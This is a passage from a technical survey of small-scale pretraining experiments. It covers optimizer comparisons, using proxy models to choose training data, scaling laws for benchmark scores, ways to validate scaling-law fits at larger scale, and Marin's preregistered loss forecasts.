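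Model shape is a possible confound. Every model has 32 layers, so the aspect ratio rises from 16 to 48 as the models grow, and an apparent effect of size could partly be an effect of shape. No experiment has shown that the changing shape made the speedup shrink. Shape also can't explain the disagreement by itself, because the speedup stayed steady in the other study, which used the same shapes. Neither result shows how the speedup would change in a family whose depth also grows.

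A faster optimizer can also change the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. Qiu and colleagues estimated the compute-optimal ratio at 9.6 tokens per parameter for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon, so training both at 20 slightly understates the performance of each. These estimates are rough, since AdamW's best ratio fell from 13.3 to 8.8 across three increasing compute budgets while Muon's rose from 6.6 to 7.3.

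### How batch size changes the winner

Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models and got a different ranking. With 720 million parameters and batches of 1 million tokens, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, neither of which is matrix-based in the form they tested. AdEMAMix combines a short running average of gradients with a very long one, and MARS uses the change from one gradient to the next to reduce noise. SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to about the Chinchilla length, but AdamW overtook it in the longest run.

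Batch size was one reason for such changes. The team trained 124-million-parameter models on the same numbers of tokens, using batches of 16,000 and 131,000 tokens. MARS, Lion and Signum did poorly with the smaller batch. Lion and Signum use only the sign of each averaged gradient, which the extra noise in small batches can flip. All three improved greatly with the larger batch, and with batches of 262,000 tokens MARS was second only to AdEMAMix.

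Wen and colleagues think that batch size explains much of the difference between the two rankings. The other study did its most thorough tuning with batches of about 0.1 million tokens or fewer, where averaging out noise helps. Their own experiments used larger batches, which have less noise to remove, so optimizers that use the matrix structure gain more. They also point to learning rates, since their best values at 520 million parameters were 0.004 to 0.008, while the other study's 720-million-parameter comparison used 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models and not retuned for every optimizer.

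Different versions of an optimizer can share a name, too. The original Muon applies no weight decay to the hidden matrices. Semenov and colleagues found that a version with weight decay on all parameters did much better at three model sizes, and that the gap grew with model size. A paper that reports a result for "Muon" needs to state which version was tested.

Which method does better also depends on how long each update takes. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW from identical starting weights on two small language models and two image models. Muon did better in every comparison with equal data. When compared by measured training time, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's calculations took over half of the time in the standard implementation. Efficient code can reduce this overhead to below 10%, but an update that takes 10% longer would still cancel a 1.1×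 saving in tokens.

The same study measured how each optimizer did with a single configuration drawn at random from a fixed list. Measured by the area under the validation curve, Muon fell short of its best result by 13.7% on average, and AdamW by 7.5%. If a developer can run only a few trials, the optimizer that is better after thorough tuning may not be the better choice.

### Evidence from much larger runs

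*Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) reviews the literature up to August 2026 and concludes that no optimizer beats AdamW in every setting. Its largest example is *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study whose experiments included a dense model with 8 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models. One mixture-of-experts model had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active per token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

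Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW in these experiments. The usual batch was 25 million tokens, far larger than in the smaller studies. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at this size and kept training well with batches two and three times as large, while AdamW became unstable and less efficient. For a developer with thousands of chips, using a larger batch may matter more than saving tokens, because it shortens the run.

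The results show that matrix-based optimizers can keep their advantage well beyond 1.2 billion parameters. They do not show how that advantage changes with size, because the study gives no speedup factor and its very large batches suit Muon and SOAP. The team also matched the typical size of Muon's updates to AdamW's and used the same learning rate for both, rather than tuning it separately for each optimizer. In their own tests, Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's best learning rate still changed with width under a common way of matching update sizes, so Muon may have been the worse-tuned of the two. On the other hand, the 72-billion-parameter Muon run increased its batch size gradually, while the AdamW run it was compared with did not.

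The method with the lower pretraining loss may also not produce the better model after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

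The same steps work for optimizers and for architectural changes, such as moving a layer's normalization from after its main calculation to before it.

1. **Choose the measure first.** Xu points out that the winner can depend on whether the limit is tokens, gradient calculations, FLOPs, time or memory. A developer short of chips should compare hours on the actual hardware, including the cost of the optimizer itself.

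2. **Spend the same amount on tuning each method.** Give the baseline and the new method equal compute for the search, and let each have its own learning rate, weight decay and batch size. The best weight decay in Wen and colleagues' experiments was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, so sharing one value would have handicapped one of them. Reporting the best loss after 4, 16 and 64 trials also shows how much the result depends on the size of the search.

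3. **Use several model sizes and data ratios.** Four sizes, each trained at 1 and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, would show both of the trends that the optimizer studies found. Derive the scaling rules for each method separately. At the largest size, halve and double the learning rate and weight decay of both methods, since an error there has the most influence on the trend.

4. **Compare final losses only.** Each run needs a learning-rate schedule that ends when the run does. Repeat the closest comparisons with new random seeds. For the 520-million-parameter AdamW models, doubling the data from 4 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio lowered the loss by 0.045, so a random difference of 0.003 changes the speedup by about 5%.

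5. **Fit a trend to the speedups.** Plot the logarithm of the speedup against the logarithm of model size, separately for each data ratio, and put an uncertainty range on the line. A speedup of 1.4× at 130 million parameters and 1.1× at 1.2 billion, for example, extrapolates to 0.87× at 10 billion, which would make the new method worse than the baseline. If each of the two measurements has an independent error of 5%, the forecast has an error of about 11%. More sizes would narrow that range and show whether a straight line is the right shape.

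## Choosing training data and predicting benchmark scores

Choosing between datasets is harder than choosing between methods, because training losses on different texts are not directly comparable. Evaluating every model on the same validation set makes the losses comparable, but which dataset looks best can then depend on the validation set used.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained a 421-million-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens from each of three collections: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web text) and the Pile (a mix of many sources, including code and scientific papers).

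| Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Loss on C4 | Average over five validation sets | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.31 | 4.13 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

Each model did best on held-out text from its own collection. The Pile model did best on average over five validation sets, but the FineWeb-Edu model was much better at predicting the correct answers to benchmark questions.

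A developer can avoid this problem by comparing benchmark scores directly, but scores may not change smoothly as loss falls. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, and its chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Its score goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The smallest proxies would appear to have learned nothing, even though their accuracy on each token was improving.

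### What equal loss implies

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared over 6,000 checkpoints to find out what determines the link between validation loss and loss on benchmark answers. For a given training set-up, the checkpoints lay close to a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K × (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

E_val and E_test are the irreducible losses on the two texts, and K and κ are fitted constants. A model moves down its curve as it trains.

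Changing the training data moved the models to a different curve, but model size, input length, learning rate, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule had little effect. Switching the architecture from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention, also hardly moved the models. Two models with equal loss on the same training data should therefore have similar losses on benchmark answers, a pattern that *Small-Scale Experiments* calls the perplexity-capability correspondence.

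This supports using proxies to compare architectures. If two architectures follow the same curve, the one with the lower forecast loss should also do better on benchmarks. Datasets have different curves, so a lower loss on a shared validation set is not enough to tell which dataset is better. In the table, the Pile and C4 models have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu. But the C4 model has a lower loss on HellaSwag (2.94 against 3.23), where the task is to choose the most plausible ending to a passage, and a higher loss on MMLU (5.04 against 4.51).

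The correspondence is only approximate. A Llama and a Mamba model with the same loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu differed by 0.01 on HellaSwag but by 0.46 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The study measured the loss on correct answers, which is not the same as accuracy. The curve fitted Mamba's results on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though the model never did better than guessing. The team trained models with at most about 420 million parameters, but also used data from published models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding layers gradually during training changed how loss translated into accuracy.

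Loss on generic web text can be a poor guide to benchmark scores when comparing models trained on different data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by this loss. The average rank correlation with the models' scores on six difficult benchmarks was 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The models also differed in their training after pretraining, so data was not the only reason for the low correlation.

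### How often small models pick the right dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of proxies for choosing data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. Each fully trained model used 100 tokens per parameter. The datasets included well-known web collections and variants with different filtering, duplicate removal and mixtures of sources.

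One study compared 25 datasets by training small models and 1-billion-parameter models on each. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, it checked whether the same dataset gave the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at both model sizes. Models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter models, gave the right order for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They put about 60 pairs in the wrong order.

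Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve to each dataset's results and extrapolating to 1 billion parameters. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size. A fitted curve can in principle show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, but extrapolation also magnifies noise in the small runs, and many of the differences between datasets are small. Even at 1 billion parameters, repeated runs on the same data varied by up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some datasets.

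The smallest usable proxy depends on the benchmark. Small models could rank datasets for ARC-Easy with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, but HellaSwag needed much more. For BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions, the only models that ranked datasets better than chance were partly trained versions of the target models.

Replacing accuracy with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer made very small proxies more useful for several benchmarks. With this measure, 0.01% of the target's compute was enough to get over 80% of pairs right on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks. The small models solved almost none of the coding problems, but some assigned more probability to the correct solutions than others did. The change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks. Once the proxies used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tended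 to be the better measure again.

Using the same models, Patel and colleagues gave each proxy worked solutions written by a larger model and measured how often the next token was among the proxy's five most likely predictions, giving more weight to common tokens. With this measure, proxies with 4 million parameters ranked over 85% of pairs correctly, using about 0.001% of the target's compute. But the researchers picked this measure as the best of 80 after seeing the results, so it may do less well on new datasets.

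Very small proxies are less reliable for choosing how much of each source to include in a mixture. In *Olmix* (2026), the rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was about 0.90 for 30-million-parameter proxies and 0.73 for 1-million-parameter ones. The best mixture can also change with scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models did best with a larger share of knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. A comparison at one model size would miss such a shift, so developers should repeat it at a second size.

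### How one learning rate can reverse the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every dataset at a given model size. But the best learning rate depends on the data, and developers normally tune the target run for the dataset they have chosen. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that developers should look for the dataset that gives the best model after tuning.

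At one learning rate, a 125-million-parameter model trained on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, had lower validation loss and higher benchmark scores than one trained on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of repetitive text. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version gave better results on both measures. In another test, with 1-billion-parameter models trained on six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality web text, a 70:30 mixture looked best at a learning rate of 0.003. After tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than that of a 50:50 mixture.

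A single training step shows how a reversal can happen. With learning rate η, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

−ηa + (η²/2)b

Here a measures how well the update from the training data also reduces the validation loss, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss counteracts this when the step is large. Suppose that dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 12, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 8:

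| Learning rate | Change in loss, dataset A | Change in loss, dataset B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0094 | −0.0086 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.035 | −0.035 | Tie |
| 0.10 | −0.040 | −0.050 | B |

At a low learning rate, the ranking depends almost entirely on a. Wang and colleagues propose training every proxy at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically 10^-5 to 10^-6. This leaves the proxies badly under-trained, so their losses can't be used to fit a scaling law, but the method uses only the order of the losses. The rate can't be arbitrarily low, because computers round off extremely small changes to the parameters.

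### Why a low rate might reveal the better dataset

One step is weak evidence about a whole training run, so Wang and colleagues also proved a result for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks where the first layer keeps its random initial values and only the second layer learns. Training such a model amounts to linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse.

An infinitely wide network of this kind has a best validation loss it could reach on each dataset. A real network misses that loss partly because its width is limited and partly because noisy batches keep pushing its parameters away from the best solution. Greater width reduces the first error, and a lower learning rate reduces the second. Suppose the best losses are 2.0 for one dataset and 2.3 for another. If each network finishes within 0.1 of its best, the first has a loss of at most 2.1 and the second at least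 2.2, so the ranking is correct. Large, well-tuned networks approach the same limits, so they give the same ranking.

The proof requires enough training steps for the network to get close to its limit at the low learning rate, but real proxies trained at a learning rate of 10^-6 stop far short of that. It also assumes that each input has only one correct output, which is not true of the next word in a text. The network in the proof does not learn in all its layers, as transformers do. The theorem makes the remedy plausible, but the experiments are the main reason to use it on language models.

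### The test on 23 data recipes

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 23 data recipes: ten variants of the Pile, three web datasets, six levels of quality filtering and four versions of DCLM with stricter removal of repetition. The proxy models had 70 million to 125 million parameters, and the main target models had 774 million and 1 billion. The team tuned each target's learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for every recipe. The project took over 20,000 training runs.

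At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and the 774-million-parameter targets was below 0.75. At learning rates below 10^-4, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxy families. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to ordering about 78% and 88% of pairs correctly. The 78% is close to the 80% in DataDecide, although the two studies used different datasets and measures.

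When the team took only the few recipes that standard proxies ranked highest, the best of them could have a loss more than 0.25 above that of the best recipe overall. In the worked example at the start, a 1-billion-parameter model would need about ten times the compute to lower its loss by that much. Proxies trained at low learning rates came much closer to picking the best recipe.

Correlations also stayed above 0.90 across the batch sizes and weight decays the team tried. In a smaller test with 14 recipes and a 410-million-parameter target, they stayed above 0.85 at 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. One 70-million-parameter proxy gave a correlation above 0.95 after 27% of its training, so the method can also save compute.

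The main weakness is again the choice of validation text. Most of these figures use loss on the Pile, and ten of the recipes were variants of the Pile. Wang and colleagues explain that at a very low learning rate, the proxy mainly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text. Rankings by benchmark score also improved in nearly all cases, which suggests that the method does more than find text resembling the Pile. Still, nobody has shown that the method works for targets much larger than 1 billion parameters or for data that a model sees more than once.

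A developer can limit the risk by first shortlisting datasets using proxy models trained at a low learning rate and evaluated on validation text that resembles the final model's intended use. The developer can then train larger models on the best three or four datasets, tune the learning rate separately for each, and compare their benchmark scores.

### Whether benchmark scores follow a scaling law

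Forecasting a benchmark score is difficult even when the dataset is settled. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They looked for tasks whose scores followed

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

and found a close fit for only 18 of the 46, or 39%. On some of the others, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. Some tasks had no visible trend or too much noise, and some showed a sudden jump that would have been hard to predict from smaller models.

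The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of these tasks with results on the same tasks in DataDecide. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the older study but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. BoolQ showed a trend in the older study but none in DataDecide, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. The studies differed in model architecture, prompts and sometimes the number of answer choices. The older study's testing software also had wrong answers for one benchmark, which Lourie and colleagues excluded.

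Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if α is 0.2 and a model scores 50%, successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 65% and 76%. Successive tenfold reductions lower it from 50% to 33%, 18% and 6%.

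They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and used it to forecast accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most earlier methods first forecast a loss from compute and then convert it to accuracy. In a separate comparison, two such methods had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct law, although the two-step methods often matched the fitted runs well. Any error in the forecast loss carries over into the conversion to accuracy, which adds its own error.

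Both results can be right because the studies tested different things:

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Existing models from two studies | New models with one training recipe |
| Tasks | 46, including unusual ones | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Score predicted from | Validation loss | Training compute |
| Scores close to guessing | Kept | Left out of the main fit |
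| Main result | 39% of tasks predictable | Average error of 2 points |

Krajewski and colleagues fit the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, which excludes the flat, noisy part of the curve where a later jump is hardest to predict. They acknowledge that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks, and that forecasts depend on the data mixture. When they trained on C4 alone, the law still worked for eight benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed close to guessing. The 39% figure depends just as much on the choice of tasks, so it does not give the odds for any particular new benchmark.

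A direct law is most useful to a developer who has a fixed recipe and proxies that already clearly beat guessing. It is less useful for choosing between datasets, since a typical error of 2 points can exceed the difference between their scores. The tested extrapolation was also short. Krajewski and colleagues recount a much longer one from 2023, in which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of coding problems from models with at least 1,000 times less compute. However, performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

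### Forecasting from models that cannot yet do the task

A direct law cannot be fitted when every proxy scores close to zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving the models hints, so that even those that fail the original benchmark get some questions right. Their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and a formula fitted to both compute and hints can forecast a larger model's score without hints. In the paper's main example, a conventional fit to the scores without hints gave too high a forecast.

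Patel and colleagues instead used their measures of how well a model follows a worked solution. They fitted the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training and forecast its scores on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. The test also followed a single model through training, so it does not show that researchers can forecast a large model's scores from small models.

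*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network, trained on the histories of published models to predict how accuracy will change. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The network can learn that some scores level off or fall, which a curve that only rises cannot represent.

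## Checking that a fit holds at larger scale

A fitting procedure picks the constants that bring the formula closest to the data, so almost any scaling law looks good on the runs used to fit it. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that the law will hold at larger scale. Porian and colleagues got an R² of 0.999 from a set-up whose exponent was badly wrong. Suppose, as a made-up example, that four proxies with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters have losses of 4.500, 3.974, 3.547 and 3.200, following a law with an irreducible loss of 1.7. A straight line fitted on logarithmic axes, which leaves out the irreducible loss, has an R² of 0.998 and passes within 0.6% of every point. For a model with 4.3 billion parameters, the line gives a loss of 1.44, while the true law gives 2.05.

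Developers can catch many such errors before the target run. The cheapest checks reuse existing results, and the costlier ones need new training runs.

### Residuals and refits

A residual is the measured loss minus the fitted loss. In the example, the straight line is about 0.5% too low at both ends and 0.5% too high in the middle. With only four points this could be chance, but the same pattern over eight or ten sizes would show that the formula lacks a term. Developers should plot the residuals against model size, token count and the ratio between them, since a trend can be visible in one plot but not in another.

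The size of the residuals matters too. If two runs that differ only in their random seed end with losses 0.003 apart and the typical residual is 0.02, something other than chance is affecting the losses, and uneven tuning is a likely cause. Residuals much smaller than the variation between seeds suggest that the formula has too many constants for the number of runs.

The developer can then refit the law several times, each time leaving out all the runs of one model size, because runs of the same size share any fault in how the developer tuned the models or counted their parameters. The developer should check how much the forecast for the target changes, since A and α can change together without affecting it.

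Dropping the smallest sizes one after another reveals more than dropping a size in the middle, which mainly exposes a single bad run. If the forecast shifts in the same direction each time, the smallest models probably do not follow the same law as the rest, which was the problem with the Kaplan study.

Dropping the largest size from a fit shows how much the forecast depends on it. The interactive page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers try this on a family of open models by lowering the largest compute budget in the fit. Setting the cut-off at 2 × 10^20 FLOPs removes the largest run from the fit and makes its predictions for 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs worse, and with an even lower cut-off the fit fails.

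Residuals and refits cannot reveal an error that grows or shrinks smoothly with model size, because the fitted constants absorb it in every fit.

### Resampling, and the unstable irreducible loss

Resampling measures how much the forecast depends on chance. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws a new sample from the existing runs with repeats allowed, refits the law and records the forecast. After a few hundred rounds, the spread of these forecasts estimates the uncertainty in the original forecast.

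Because each data point from a tuned proxy is the best result of a search, the bootstrap should resample configurations within each model size. Even then, a bootstrap sample contains the original best configuration about 63% of the time, so many refits reuse the same points and the spread can be too small. Splitting the search into separate samples avoids this.

*Small-Scale Experiments* compares scaling laws fitted to separate samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one such sample takes about a sixth of the compute of a single 1-billion-parameter run. The laws agreed well near the data but diverged at larger scales because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed greatly.

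The example at the start can show how this happens. The three laws below agree exactly at the smallest and largest proxies:

| Irreducible loss, E | Exponent | 4 million | 8 million | 17 million | 34 million | 268 million | 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.286 | 4.500 | 3.979 | 3.551 | 3.200 | 2.483 | 2.000 |
| 1.7 | 0.300 | 4.500 | 3.974 | 3.547 | 3.200 | 2.504 | 2.050 |
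| 1.8 | 0.316 | 4.500 | 3.969 | 3.543 | 3.200 | 2.526 | 2.103 |

Within the fitted range, neighbouring laws differ by at most 0.005, which is not much more than the variation between seeds. At 4.3 billion parameters they differ by 0.05, and for still larger models the gap approaches 0.1, the difference between their values of E. The proxies provide little information about E because their losses are so far above it. Even the largest proxy has a loss of 3.2, of which 1.5 is reducible.

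Anyone who compares two methods by extrapolating far enough is therefore comparing two estimates of the irreducible loss, E. According to the same study, these estimates become reliable only once the losses begin to level off. A developer can check for this problem without resampling by fixing E at several plausible values, refitting the other constants and seeing how much the forecast changes. If values of E that fit almost equally well lead to different decisions, the developer needs larger proxies.

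Resampling does not detect a bias that all the runs share, which is why the interval in the reconstruction of the Kaplan set-up was narrow but wrong.

### Predicting a larger size

For the next check, the developer freezes the fit, forecasts the loss of a model larger than any in it, and then trains that model. The new model should be large enough that the plausible laws predict clearly different losses. In the table, the predictions of the laws with E = 1.6 and E = 1.8 differ by 0.043 at 268 million parameters. They would differ by only 0.012 at 67 million, one doubling past the largest proxy, and a small tuning error could hide that difference. However, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, one run at 268 million parameters takes 64 times the compute of a run at 34 million.

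Whether the larger model's loss is above or below the forecast helps explain the error. If the loss is higher, the law may be too steep or the larger model may be badly tuned, and a second run with another learning rate can help tell which. If the loss is lower, the larger proxies may have been under-tuned, or the fit may have put the irreducible loss too high. Bad tuning of the larger model cannot explain a lower loss.

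A held-out size is a fair test only once. If a developer tries five formulas and keeps the one that best predicts the larger model, that model has become part of the fit. This is why *Small-Scale Experiments* kept its largest models for a final test.

The best-known test of this kind from before 2025 is in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, by Gadre and colleagues. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets and predicted the losses of two large runs, each from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One run trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter, and the other trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Together, the runs tested whether the law held for much longer training as well as for larger models. But the paper published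 the forecasts and results together, so readers had to trust that nobody had adjusted the formula after seeing the results.

A larger model can also pass a short trial and fail later. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, learned this with a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Marin's retrospective, the run largely scaled up an 8-billion-parameter recipe, which mostly transferred. But between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, the loss became unstable, although trials with 22 billion and 70 billion parameters had been smooth, according to Marin's log of the repair. The team had to add normalization of the attention vectors partway through training, a remedy that Wortsman and colleagues had studied in small models. A scaling law for final loss doesn't model instability during training, so developers need a separate test that runs for enough steps for instability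 to appear.

### Four diagnostics, tried on normalization layers

*Small-Scale Experiments* proposes four diagnostics to use in addition to extrapolation, each of which tests an assumption behind the use of small models. It tries them on where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, a question whose answer is already known.

Normalization rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. If h is the running list that passes through the model and F is the calculation inside a layer, the two designs are

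post-norm: h ← norm(h + F(h))

pre-norm: h ← h + F(norm(h))

The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm and needed delicate tuning. Researchers introduced pre-norm in 2018 to make training more stable. In an influential 2019 comparison, pre-norm did better in most settings, but post-norm did better for translation with plenty of training data. A theoretical analysis largely settled the matter only in 2020, by showing that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. Pre-norm's advantage is greatest in deep models, so it was expensive to find by experiment.

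For the new comparison, the team drew random configurations at three widely spaced sizes:

| Parameters | Post-norm configurations | Pre-norm configurations | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 511 | 128 | Fitting |
| 34 million | 512 | 128 | Fitting |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | Held out |

All of this took about as much compute as 4.6 runs with 1 billion parameters, and the held-out size accounted for 4 of those.

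The losses from random search can help show whether the search has reached the best settings. Near the optimum, they should follow the distribution predicted by the theory that Lourie and colleagues had tested earlier. If they don't, the search has probably missed the optimum. The pre-norm losses matched this distribution readily, but the post-norm losses matched it only among a smaller share of the best configurations, so good post-norm settings are harder to find.

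If tuning does not get easier as models grow, settings found on small models may fail on large ones. As the pre-norm models grew, their losses clustered in a clear peak near the best value. The post-norm losses shifted only slightly, and a second group of runs stayed at a worse loss.

To check whether loss still tracked capability, the team plotted accuracy against pretraining loss on several tasks easy enough for small models, such as ARC-Easy. Both designs followed the same trend, so the team could compare them by loss alone.

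The pre-norm law predicted the losses of the held-out 134-million-parameter models very well. The post-norm law did reasonably well, though the team thinks more tuning would improve it. The laws predicted the held-out losses about equally well whether the team fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design or a single value for both.

The team then combined all three sizes. Pre-norm scaled better within the range they had tested. Far beyond that range, post-norm overtook pre-norm if the fits used separate values for the irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they used a shared value. The held-out test could not settle which version of the fit was right, because both had passed it.

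Sharing the value makes sense if irreducible loss reflects how unpredictable the text is, because it should then be the same for two models trained on the same text. But the fitted E also includes any loss that more parameters and tokens fail to remove. A design with a flaw that scaling doesn't fix could therefore have a higher E, and sharing the value would hide that difference.

The choice of sizes made E especially hard to estimate. Training a model of one size on different numbers of tokens determines B, β and the sum E + A/N^α, but not the sum's separate parts. Two sizes give only two sums for three constants, E, A and α, so many values of E match the data equally well unless the fit ties α to β. Adding the third size gives each design three sums for three constants, with none left over to test the formula. If the designs share E, there are six sums for five constants. Widely spaced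 sizes are good for measuring a slope, but measuring how the curve bends takes more sizes.

The team prefers pre-norm because it was easier to tune at every stage and did better where the laws are most reliable. The team tried four times as many configurations for post-norm at the two smaller sizes, so too little tuning there is unlikely to explain its worse results. But at 134 million parameters, the team tried no extra configurations for post-norm, even though it was harder to tune. The team also already knew which design had won, so the case study is weaker evidence than correctly answering an open question would be.

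### Forecasts published before the run

A developer can also publish the forecast before the target run starts, which is called preregistration. This requires almost nothing beyond the run itself, and it prevents anyone from choosing the formula, the excluded runs or the validation text to suit the result. It cannot prevent a bad run, because the developer learns whether the forecast was right only after the run has used the compute.

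Marin did this in 2026 with Delphi, a family of models for studying scaling. The largest has 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOPs. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of this model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run, which is consistent with a fit to budgets of up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The suite also has held-out models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs, which would have shown a drifting forecast earlier and with much less compute.

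The team had much to fix after the 32-billion-parameter run, for which, Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, admits, they had more or less guessed the hyperparameters. Delphi replaced the guesses with a recipe that turns any compute budget into a complete set of settings. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the card for a smaller model in the suite, shows how much stayed the same between scales:

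| | 3 × 10^20 FLOPs | 10^23 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 25 billion |
| Tokens | 7.0 billion | 628 billion |
| Width × depth | 3,328 × 33 | 5,376 × 51 |
| Aspect ratio | 101 | 105 |
| Batch size, tokens | 0.13 million | 8.4 million |
| Updates | 53,131 | 74,883 |
| Warmup, share of run | 10% | 10% |
| Learning-rate decay, share of run | 20% | 20% |

The smaller model is trained on only about one token per parameter, so it is one of the deliberately unbalanced points on an IsoFLOP curve. Its shape and schedule still match those of the large model. Warmup takes a tenth of every run, which avoids the distortion that a fixed-length warmup caused in the Kaplan study. Every model also normalizes its attention vectors from the start, which the 32-billion-parameter model did not do.

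The optimizer, AdamH, holds the overall size of each weight matrix at its initial value. Weight decay then has nothing to do, and the team could drop it from the recipe, leaving one setting fewer to transfer. The learning rate follows a rule like CompleteP, with an additional factor for the length of training:

(T₀/T)^0.3, where T₀ is 2.5 billion tokens

For the largest run, this factor alone divides the learning rate by 5.2. The square-root rule that some other developers use would have divided it by 16. A forecast for a run like this tests the scaling law and the hyperparameter rule together, so an accurate forecast is evidence that both worked. The 0.2% figure applies only to loss. Marin forecasts benchmark scores in two steps, and its models scored close to chance on the benchmarks below about 10^21 FLOPs.

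The next preregistered run also used 10^23 FLOPs, and trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252, and the site that reposted the announcement described the result as better than predicted. Hall puts the result within 1% of the forecast, which means a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.27. A loss below the forecast is good for the model's users, but it counts against the scaling law as much as an equal miss above it.

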